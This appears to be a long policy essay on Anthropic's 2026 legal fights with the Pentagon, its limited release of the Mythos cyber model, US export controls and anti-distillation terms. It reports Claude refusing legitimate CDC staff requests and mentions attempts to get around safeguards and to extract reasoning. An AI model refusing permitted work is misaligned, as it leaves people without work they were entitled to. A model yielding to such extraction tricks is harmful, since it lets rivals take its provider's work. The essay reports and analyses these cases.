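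The formal designation was much narrower than that announcement. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the court earlier in the case that defence contractors could still use Claude in their other work. It said they could also use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Department of War separately told them not to. Few customers could have known this in March, when more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic in alarm. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

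Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway.

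Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words in assessing motive. Hegseth's announcement attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote the four-page memorandum that supplied the department's entire rationale and dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. He argued in it that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

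The government replied that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly about it. Lin didn't believe this. In the two years the two limits had been in force, the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and had recorded no supply chain concern. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

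This evidence shows fairly convincingly that the department did not fear sabotage. It is less clear that the department made the designation because of Anthropic's speech, since Anthropic gave its final refusal and published its criticism on the same day, 26 February. Michael's complaint about the press is better evidence of retaliation than the timing is.

Lin also found that the government had violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, by publicly labeling Anthropic a danger and barring it from federal work without first telling it why. A hearing might have changed the outcome, because Michael mainly feared that Anthropic would disable Claude during an operation, which it had no means of doing. The government dropped that claim during the lawsuit and argued instead that a future version of Claude might have hidden flaws. Lin answered that the department tests every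 new version and decides whether to install it.

Lin read the statute as covering covert, hostile acts, which a supplier does not commit by openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing.

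Courts usually give the government more latitude when it acts as a customer. Lin held that this latitude did not apply because a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors go well beyond choosing a supplier. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the looser test. But she repeated that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her judgment did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept either limit, and the Pentagon could still end its contracts by lawful means.

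### The refusals at the CDC

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the staff's prompts. Lin did not describe the prompts, but a safeguard against biological weapons could plausibly block legitimate questions at an agency that studies dangerous diseases.

Lin regarded this as an ordinary customer problem that Anthropic had fixed. She saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or carelessness, or was unhappy with the solution. The D.C. Circuit, however, counted such refusals in the department's favour. It wrote that restrictions built into Claude had "on more than one occasion" stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

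The incident shows that a developer's safeguards can unintentionally block lawful public work, which is a good reason for a buyer to worry. But it is weak evidence against Claude Gov, the product the Pentagon used, and it had nothing to do with the two disputed limits, which existed only in the contract. The natural remedy is to test the model on the agency's real tasks and have the developer adjust it, which is roughly what happened.

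### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The news site Bot Mutiny quotes much of their reasoning in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Katsas read the definition literally, so "any person" included an American company with no hostile purpose. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates the product's design when it trains each version of Claude to refuse certain tasks, and this may "deny" the customer some of the product's function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic did this "with noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

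This makes practical sense, because an officer whose software refuses an instruction during a battle faces the same problem whatever the manufacturer's intentions. The wording of the two laws also differs, and Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. An exclusion under the 2018 law can therefore remain in force even though the designation under the older law no longer is.

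Anthropic argued that it had no back door or kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Lin had concluded the opposite from much the same facts, because the department can test a new version and reject it. Both points are fair, since the department can reject new versions but will soon be using an obsolete model if it keeps doing so.

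The majority's argument is too broad because it applies to every developer. All of them train their models to refuse some requests, and nobody can fully predict what any of these models will do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model of its kind. OpenAI runs filters that can block the department's requests as they arrive, which seems to fit the majority's definition of manipulation better than Anthropic's two contractual limits do.

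The D.C. Circuit majority had a further reason for singling out Anthropic. It thought the dispute over Claude's role in the Maduro operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. That is a reason for distrust, though a modest one after Amodei's assurance that he did not object.

Bot Mutiny reports that the majority gave the department wide latitude on procedure. It reasoned that Hegseth was entitled to "a clean break" instead of a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. It also considered any failure to give advance notice harmless, because the department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth declined on 3 June to reconsider. This reasoning is hard to accept in full. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final on 27 February, so his refusal to change his mind in June is weak evidence of what an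 earlier and more open-minded hearing might have achieved.

The majority also rejected the free speech claim. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department acted because Anthropic refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". On this view, the refusal was commercial conduct. If such refusals counted as speech, any company that lost government work after a disagreement over terms could claim that officials had punished its opinions.

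Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence for the majority's account. On 24 February, two days before Amodei published his refusal, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation unless Anthropic accepted the clause. Michael's memorandum is the best evidence against that account, because he listed Anthropic's behaviour in the press among his reasons. Lin reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement, which contain most of the abuse, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law. This difference explains part of the courts' disagreement about motive, but both relied on Michael's account of the department's reasons and drew different conclusions from it.

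### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the same definition and reached the opposite result. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing an unwanted function, and judges often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the specific words before it. Bot Mutiny reports that Henderson therefore took "manipulate" to mean intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. A supplier who states a restriction in the contract, explains it and enforces it has not deceived anyone. She concluded that Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

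Her reading gives the definition a limit that the majority's lacks. Every software company decides what its product will and won't do. If that alone counts as manipulation, the definition no longer separates dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones, and whether a company is excluded depends almost entirely on the secretary's opinion of it. An exclusion would still require a written finding that it was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, but the majority accepted such a finding here without requiring a detailed inquiry.

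Some of the text favours the majority over Henderson. The list also includes extracting data, which a supplier could do openly and still create a security problem. The 2018 law says "any person" where the older one says "an adversary", and Congress may have chosen the wider phrase on purpose. But the wider phrase could be there to cover a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee, who can sabotage a system without being an adversary of the United States. A law that covers them need not cover an honest supplier. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Lawfare, 2026), Kevin Frazier also sided against the majority, criticising it for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats.

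Henderson also worried that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". This power can have an effect even if Pentagon officials rarely use it, because a developer that has watched Anthropic's case can work out what might happen if it refuses. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, similarly warned of new uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The uncertainty is real, though the association has an interest in the outcome, since it had joined a brief in support of Anthropic and its members sell to the government.

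The ruling also gives developers an incentive to keep their limits vague, which may be safer than publishing them and enforcing them openly. Customers should want this openness from a private rule-maker, but under the majority's reading it doesn't protect the developer, and it gives the government a clear record of the refusal.

### Support for the government

The D.C. Circuit lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic, including one from 149 former judges and others from retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Dean Ball also joined a brief supporting Anthropic, although he doubted that companies should set limits of this kind. The only outside brief for the government came from Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump.

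The government's position is stronger than the number of briefs suggests. An exclusion covers Claude in the products that other contractors supply to the department, which cancelling one contract would not have done. Judges are also poorly placed to decide how much doubt about a supplier a military can tolerate. If they required proof of bad intent, the department might have to keep using a product it distrusted until something went wrong.

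Lin answered the concern about subcontractors by noting that Michael's memorandum did not mention it and that ordinary procurement rules already offer ways to handle it. The argument from judicial modesty is better, but it supports letting the Pentagon stop buying Claude much more than it supports calling Anthropic a danger to national security, which goes beyond what a dissatisfied customer needs.

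### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full D.C. Circuit, to hear the case again. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier cases and Lin's judgment.

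In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Lawfare, 20 November 2026), Samuel Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, especially when Morse chose them because the court had intervened. No decision on the petition had been reported as of 5 December 2026, and the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

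A rehearing would not settle whether Anthropic's limits were good. Lin protected Anthropic's right to argue for them without punishment, and Katsas was willing to assume its intentions were noble. Neither court considered whether Claude was too unreliable to control a weapon, or whether the government should be free to build profiles of Americans from data it buys. The judges reviewed the government's response to the limits, so the limits have still had no independent review.

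### Rules that public bodies could make instead

The Pentagon already had a better way to reject Anthropic's limits, through its contract terms. In a memorandum on AI issued on 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract through which the department buys AI services, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

This was a fairly respectable rule by the standards that apply to a company's restrictions. Hegseth published it and addressed it to every supplier. Many people can accept his reason, that commanders should not have to answer to a vendor, even if they disagree. A developer that disliked the clause could decline the work, at least until the department began to treat declining as a security risk. The department was also open to some negotiation, since it later accepted extra wording on surveillance from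 OpenAI.

The clause's weakness is that it permits whatever the law has not yet forbidden, including the kind of surveillance that Amodei objected to.

The General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, has proposed its own AI contract clause. Civilian agencies have a weaker case than the military for demanding any lawful use, because they rarely face emergencies in which a contractual limit could lead to deaths. Such a demand would not have solved the CDC's problem, because the model's training blocked the agency's staff, and contractual permission does not make a model answer. The CDC would also need a right to a version suited to its work.

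Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the two limits. The act lets the president require companies to give priority to orders for national defence. Lin thought this threat undercut the later designation, because using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a country can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but forcing a company to keep supplying software makes little sense as a precaution against sabotage by that company.

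Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court had to decide whether the act can remove restrictions from a contract or make a developer retrain a model. Using the act that way would have required Anthropic to serve one customer on that customer's terms, ending a freedom to decline that even many critics of its limits accept.

Members of Congress have introduced bills that would write limits on military AI into law, and others, including the security technologist Bruce Schneier, have argued for legislation. The dispute provides much of the case for a statute, because Anthropic's limits protected the public only while the Pentagon used Claude. A statute would bind the department whichever model it bought and whoever was secretary. It would also answer Luckey's objection, because voters can remove the people who write statutes.

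Legislation would still be hard to draft. Congress would have to define mass surveillance and decide whether the term covers records that the government buys. It would face the same hard cases Michael raised, and the department's lawyers would still interpret the law. But Congress can hold hearings, demand reports and amend a law that works badly, whereas the public had no part in the emails between Michael and Amodei.

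Congress may not act, as Ball and Amodei both feared, but if it did, Amodei's case for keeping his restrictions in the meantime would weaken. If Congress banned the two uses, Anthropic's limits would become largely redundant, like its ban on malware. If it debated them and expressly allowed them, Anthropic could no longer say that it was waiting for the law to catch up. Anthropic could still decline to take part, or warn that Claude was not reliable enough for the job, but Congress, which has a better claim to decide, would have rejected its political argument.

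## Claude Mythos: choosing which organisations and countries may buy

Anthropic accepted the Pentagon as a customer but argued with it about two uses. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but refused to sell it to the public, and picked about 50 organisations that could use it. They used the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers could exploit them, so Anthropic was in effect choosing who got protection first.

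### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview can search a program's code for flaws that let an attacker break in, and can write code that exploits them. A bank checking its own systems and a criminal planning to rob it would ask the model for much the same thing. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic called the model "strikingly capable" at this work. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling.

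Fortune (2026) noted that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, could already find unknown flaws in working software, and that OpenAI had classed its own model from that month as highly capable at cybersecurity. Both companies put those models on the market. Anthropic was more worried about Mythos and reportedly warned senior officials in private that it made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year.

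Anthropic's solution was Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to the model. Anthropic expected their head start to be short, predicting in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

### The first 50 partners and the next 150

The AI vendor WaveSpeed lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services run large cloud businesses, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple make hardware. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Anthropic offered $100 million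 in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. He thought the precautions reasonable but called the decision to limit access bad news for "those of us who are not trusted partners".

All eleven named partners are American. Their software runs in most countries, so when Microsoft fixes a flaw, it protects people far beyond the United States. But a foreign power company also has its own software, which no American partner was likely to check.

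On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said that a successful attack on the code of any of its partners could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

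This described organisations Anthropic had already chosen more than it set a rule that others could apply to themselves. In the announcement, Anthropic did not name the 150, explain how it estimated the number of people affected or spell out the security requirements. It promised to prioritise essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source code and safety testers in later rounds. That helped outsiders guess whether they might be next, but a water company that had heard nothing still couldn't tell whether Anthropic had considered and rejected it.

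### The EU's cybersecurity agency

The European Union spent the spring trying to get access to Mythos for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. Britain was better placed because its AI Security Institute had been able to test the model early, as heise online noted in *Anthropic opens Mythos*. According to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model the following week.

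Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and then offered ENISA a place in Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described ENISA as the first EU agency to get access. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source who said that the two sides first had to agree on terms and a framework for secure access. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that it did not get the newer version, 5.1.

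The EU had a fair complaint about April and May, when American companies were repairing their software and no EU institution could examine the model. It is harder to say who was to blame for the lack of access in the summer, because the European side had security arrangements to make, negotiations were continuing, and for 18 days in June an American export order would have barred ENISA from accessing the model without a licence.

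ENISA also fits Anthropic's published criterion badly, because it advises governments on security and does not maintain code that 100 million people depend on. Anthropic could still have good reasons to admit a public authority, which can warn member states and check Anthropic's claims about the model. But if those were its reasons, it used an unpublished standard, and other public authorities could ask why they did not qualify.

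### A public version and a vetted version

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. According to Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), when a Fable user asked for help with high-risk cybersecurity or biology, the system passed the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's use for AI research without disclosing it.

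Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. It seems to have solved the problem largely by accepting less precise safeguards, since it soon acknowledged that many users found Fable's too broad. That was reasonable, because most people never ask a model to attack anything and are better off with an over-broad filter than with no access. The filter affected security professionals more, because it blocked much of their ordinary work.

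Anthropic then widened access in stages. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026), it explained that the greatest risk comes from letting users direct the model freely, and that users who receive only a suggested repair have much less opportunity to misuse it. So Anthropic let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans their own code and lists flaws and suggested fixes. It also began building the model into its partners' security products.

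In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Any customer in a supported region can buy Fable. Security teams can apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse.

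Within seven months, Anthropic went from inviting 50 organisations to accepting applications from anyone in two professions. It still decides which applicants to approve.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began with identity checks instead of a list of important organisations. It opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated verification and added more levels in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak.

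An individual needs a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key, and must then prove their identity. People under 18 or in some regions cannot join. Companies apply separately. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks them for professional information about their intended use and asks whether they work for a government. It also concedes there that these checks will not prevent all misuse.

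Customers approved for Daybreak Blue, the lower level, get fewer refusals from some general models. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and gives access to OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models, except the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, which requires a further approval. At either level, customers may test only systems that they own or have permission to test.

These rules are more open than Glasswing's. A freelance tester with no famous clients can read most of the conditions and apply, whereas Anthropic initially selected organisations by how much damage an attack on them would do. But meeting the published conditions doesn't guarantee approval, and a rejected applicant can do little about it. According to an older version of OpenAI's help page, verification "does not support retries or appeals". According to the newer version, OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt, but its support staff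 still cannot overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it.

This matters when OpenAI makes a mistake. It admitted that a verification error had led it to remove some individuals from Daybreak Blue. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not promise that they would succeed. One user wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that they lost access through this error after more than a month, reapplied and failed. They said support told them it could not restore the earlier result. This is only one user's account, but it closely matches OpenAI's stated policy.

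OpenAI is justified in withholding details of its checks, because explaining why they rejected someone could help an impostor get through next time. But that risk is no reason to refuse to let a person review a case in which OpenAI knows its own system failed.

Anthropic mentioned no appeal in its announcements about Mythos either.

### How the government took over part of the decision

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used compulsory powers against Anthropic.

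His letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that the Commerce Department was now treating Anthropic's models as too dangerous for foreigners, after the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company as too dangerous for the government's own use.

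Lutnick feared that Chinese and Russian military intelligence could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report summarised in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). Another American company had told officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

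Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, and the government published neither the letter nor its evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether Lutnick had stopped a real danger or overreacted to a routine flaw. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that some people suspected he had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The timing makes that suspicion understandable, but David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, offered a simpler explanation. He said that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Anthropic should have expected such a description to draw the government's attention.

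On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Quartz (2026) reported that roughly 100 organisations were approved. Fable remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). OpenAI did so at the government's request, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

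Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised, among other things, to look for security risks and address them. Fable returned worldwide the next day.

The government's influence continued after the export order. On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use new frontier models. The article, which ChinaTechNews reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people. Under a new programme called Gold Eagle, developers would reportedly need Washington's approval before admitting partners to a launch. A White House official denied this and said release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

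Both accounts could be partly true. A company may be legally free to refuse a government request and still feel pressure to comply after what happened to Anthropic on 12 June. The CNBC report is more believable because OpenAI openly limited sales of GPT-5.6 to approved customers before any law required it. But this shows government control over only one launch, and the evidence for a permanent system is much weaker.

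The rules for joining the government's list of trusted partners were also unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America". The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the text had not been released. The largest developers had seen it, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview, and that groups on the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

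As of December 2026, Anthropic needs no export licence for the Mythos and Fable models that Lutnick's letter covered, and it vets applicants through its own programmes. It has described the expansion of Glasswing as a collaboration with the US government. It is still unclear how much say officials have over individual partners.

### Anthropic's ownership rule and the export order

Anthropic restricted foreign customers long before Lutnick did. In September 2025, it barred companies majority-owned by entities in unsupported regions such as China. Anthropic said that Chinese authorities could compel such companies to cooperate, and that the companies could advance their own AI through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

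TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the rule could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that gives up that much probably believes at least some of its own security argument, although it would also benefit from keeping Claude away from future rivals.

Ownership is a crude measure of how dangerous a customer is, since the logistics firm in Singapore that wants to sort invoices poses little risk, and a spy could work through a company with no Chinese shareholders. But Anthropic can't investigate every customer's loyalties, and a clear threshold leaves less room for favouritism than judging each customer individually.

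| | Ownership rule, September 2025 | Export order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it | Anthropic | The Commerce Secretary |
| Authority | A seller's freedom to choose its customers | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations |
| Whom it excluded | Companies majority-owned from unsupported regions | All foreign nationals without a licence |
| What it covered | All Claude models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
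| Publication | Public announcement | Private letter |
| Means of challenge | Complaint to Anthropic, or arbitration for an existing customer | Licence application or federal lawsuit |

Lutnick's formal authority for the order was open to question. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. According to the law firm, the order was new in three ways. It appeared to treat an AI model itself as controlled technology, it treated remote use of a model as an export, and it applied a rule about particular countries to every foreigner. The Commerce Department had advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering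 a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government rule's main advantage is that customers can challenge it in court. Lutnick had to cite a statute, and a customer could ask a judge whether he had read it correctly. The firm in Singapore has no comparable claim against Anthropic, because American law lets a private seller refuse to sell to it without a good reason. But this advantage was limited, because the order cut customers off overnight and lasted only 18 days, much less time than a lawsuit usually takes.

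In other respects the private rule was better, because Anthropic told the public who was excluded and why, and aimed the rule at a particular group it considered risky. Lutnick's order applied equally to a British hospital and a Russian intelligence officer. Anthropic wrote that government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Both the order and Anthropic's choice of its first 50 partners fell well short of that standard.

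### Whether any company can choose fairly

The best argument against letting Anthropic choose is that a fair order of access depends on political questions. A power company in Denmark, which has about six million inhabitants, could never reach Anthropic's seemingly neutral figure of 100 million people, however badly a blackout hurt the Danes. Someone has to decide whether to protect the largest number of people, the most vulnerable ones or an equal share in each country. Governments make such choices when a vaccine is scarce, and citizens can at least vote against those who chose badly.

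Access also affects competition. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they help decide which security companies can offer the most advanced tools. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos from the start, while rivals outside the programme had to compete without it. Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic, was also a launch partner. Amazon's cloud business probably justified its inclusion, but Anthropic had no independent body to confirm that.

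This argument shows that the choice is political, but not that a company must not make it. A developer with a dangerous model cannot avoid choosing. Selling to everyone would favour attackers who are quick to exploit flaws. Selling to nobody would leave all defenders equally unprepared for the next company's model, and selling to the highest bidder would favour the rich. A lottery would still need rules about who may enter.

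The US government is not obviously a fairer judge for the rest of the world either. Danes cannot vote for Lutnick or Amodei, and Lutnick has a duty to put American interests first. Some Americans also distrust him with this power. In *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, the policy analyst Neil Chilson warned that gaps in the June executive order could let officials favour particular companies. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected to the order's trusted partners clause but welcomed other parts of it.

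### The case for acting early, and who profits

In April 2026 no statute governed how Anthropic should handle a model like Mythos. If Anthropic had released it and waited for Congress, attackers could have used it for months, and no later law could have undone their break-ins, whereas a temporary restriction is much easier to reverse. The case for acting before Congress legislated is stronger here than it was in Amodei's dispute with the Pentagon, because hardly anyone disputes that hospitals and power stations should be able to repair their software before criminals attack it.

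Events have also supported Anthropic's claim that the head start would be short. Quartz reported that in July the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat both on at least one independent benchmark. General benchmarks do not measure hacking directly, but a model that did so well on them was probably not far behind in hacking.

The security case justifies holding Mythos back and admitting defenders first, but it provides little basis for choosing among them. It also weakens with time. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking and repairing the flaws that Mythos finds, so extending the first partners' exclusive access would bring diminishing benefits, while everyone still waiting would remain exposed.

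A more cynical reading is that scarcity was good for business. A model too dangerous to sell attracts attention, and companies that fear being left out may sign larger contracts. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares around the time of the June expansion, which made a reputation for having the most powerful model especially valuable. Free credits also fit this reading, because they cost Anthropic less than their face value and encourage important customers to depend on Claude.

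But a company interested only in scarcity would have kept access restricted. Anthropic released a public version after two months, let ordinary business customers scan their code with Mythos in August, and opened applications for Mythos more widely by November. It also gave up immediate sales of its best model. Anthropic probably did benefit from the publicity, which is a good reason to want outside checks on its choices but not much evidence that the danger was invented.

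### Answers to the five questions

Anthropic withholds Mythos mainly because the model could be used to harm third parties, a reason supported by what Anthropic knows about the model's capabilities. A hospital on the waiting list could accept that reason, because it would suffer if criminals got the model, but it would find its place in the queue harder to accept. The ownership rule is harder to justify to the people it excludes, because it combines a security concern with a political preference for American and allied power.

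Anthropic published the ownership rule when it tightened the restriction, but it described its Glasswing criteria only after picking the first partners. The delay was excusable in an emergency but became less so as the programme grew. OpenAI gives individual applicants much clearer conditions. The White House's list of trusted partners was the least transparent, because organisations outside the administration could not find out how to qualify.

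Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI applies its rules evenly, because neither company has released figures for these programmes on how many organisations applied, from which countries and industries, and how many it refused. There may be an innocent explanation for why ENISA waited so long when Britain had early access, but Anthropic has not given one.

Neither company's programme includes independent review. They could add it without publishing their security checks, for example by letting an outside panel with suitable clearance examine disputed refusals in private. Companies that sell synthetic DNA also have to screen customers for dangerous intentions, and they have gone further towards shared rules.

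Alternatives have improved most since April, when a defender without an invitation had no equivalent to Mythos. Such a defender can now scan its code with Mythos inside Claude Security or apply to either company for fewer safeguards. Even the lower tier is useful, since Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6 percent on one set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 76.3 percent for Mythos 5.2. The firm in Singapore cannot apply to Anthropic for any of these options because its owners are Chinese, but it could use Kimi K3 to sort its invoices.

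## Terms that stop customers from building competing AI

In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3, and two other developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. It said this broke its regional restrictions and its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing model. OpenAI and Google have similar rules. A ban on building competing models protects the seller's business much more directly than a ban on malware does, though Anthropic also defends it on safety grounds.

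### How one model learns from another

Anthropic was complaining about distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's skill without its developer having to repeat all the original work. Anthropic called distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method", and developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objected to rivals distilling Claude without permission and targeting the abilities it thinks set Claude apart, such as complex reasoning and coding.

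Nathan Lambert, who researches open-weight models, discussed these accusations in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He suspected that the Chinese labs were tricking Claude into revealing its reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers, because that is especially useful for training. He had little sympathy for Anthropic if the labs had only paid for ordinary answers. He complained that Anthropic had published too few facts for its claims to be fully believable.

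A rival can also use a model to write and debug the software that trains the rival's own model. This isn't distillation, because none of the answers become training data, but developers' terms are broad enough to cover it.

### What the clauses cover

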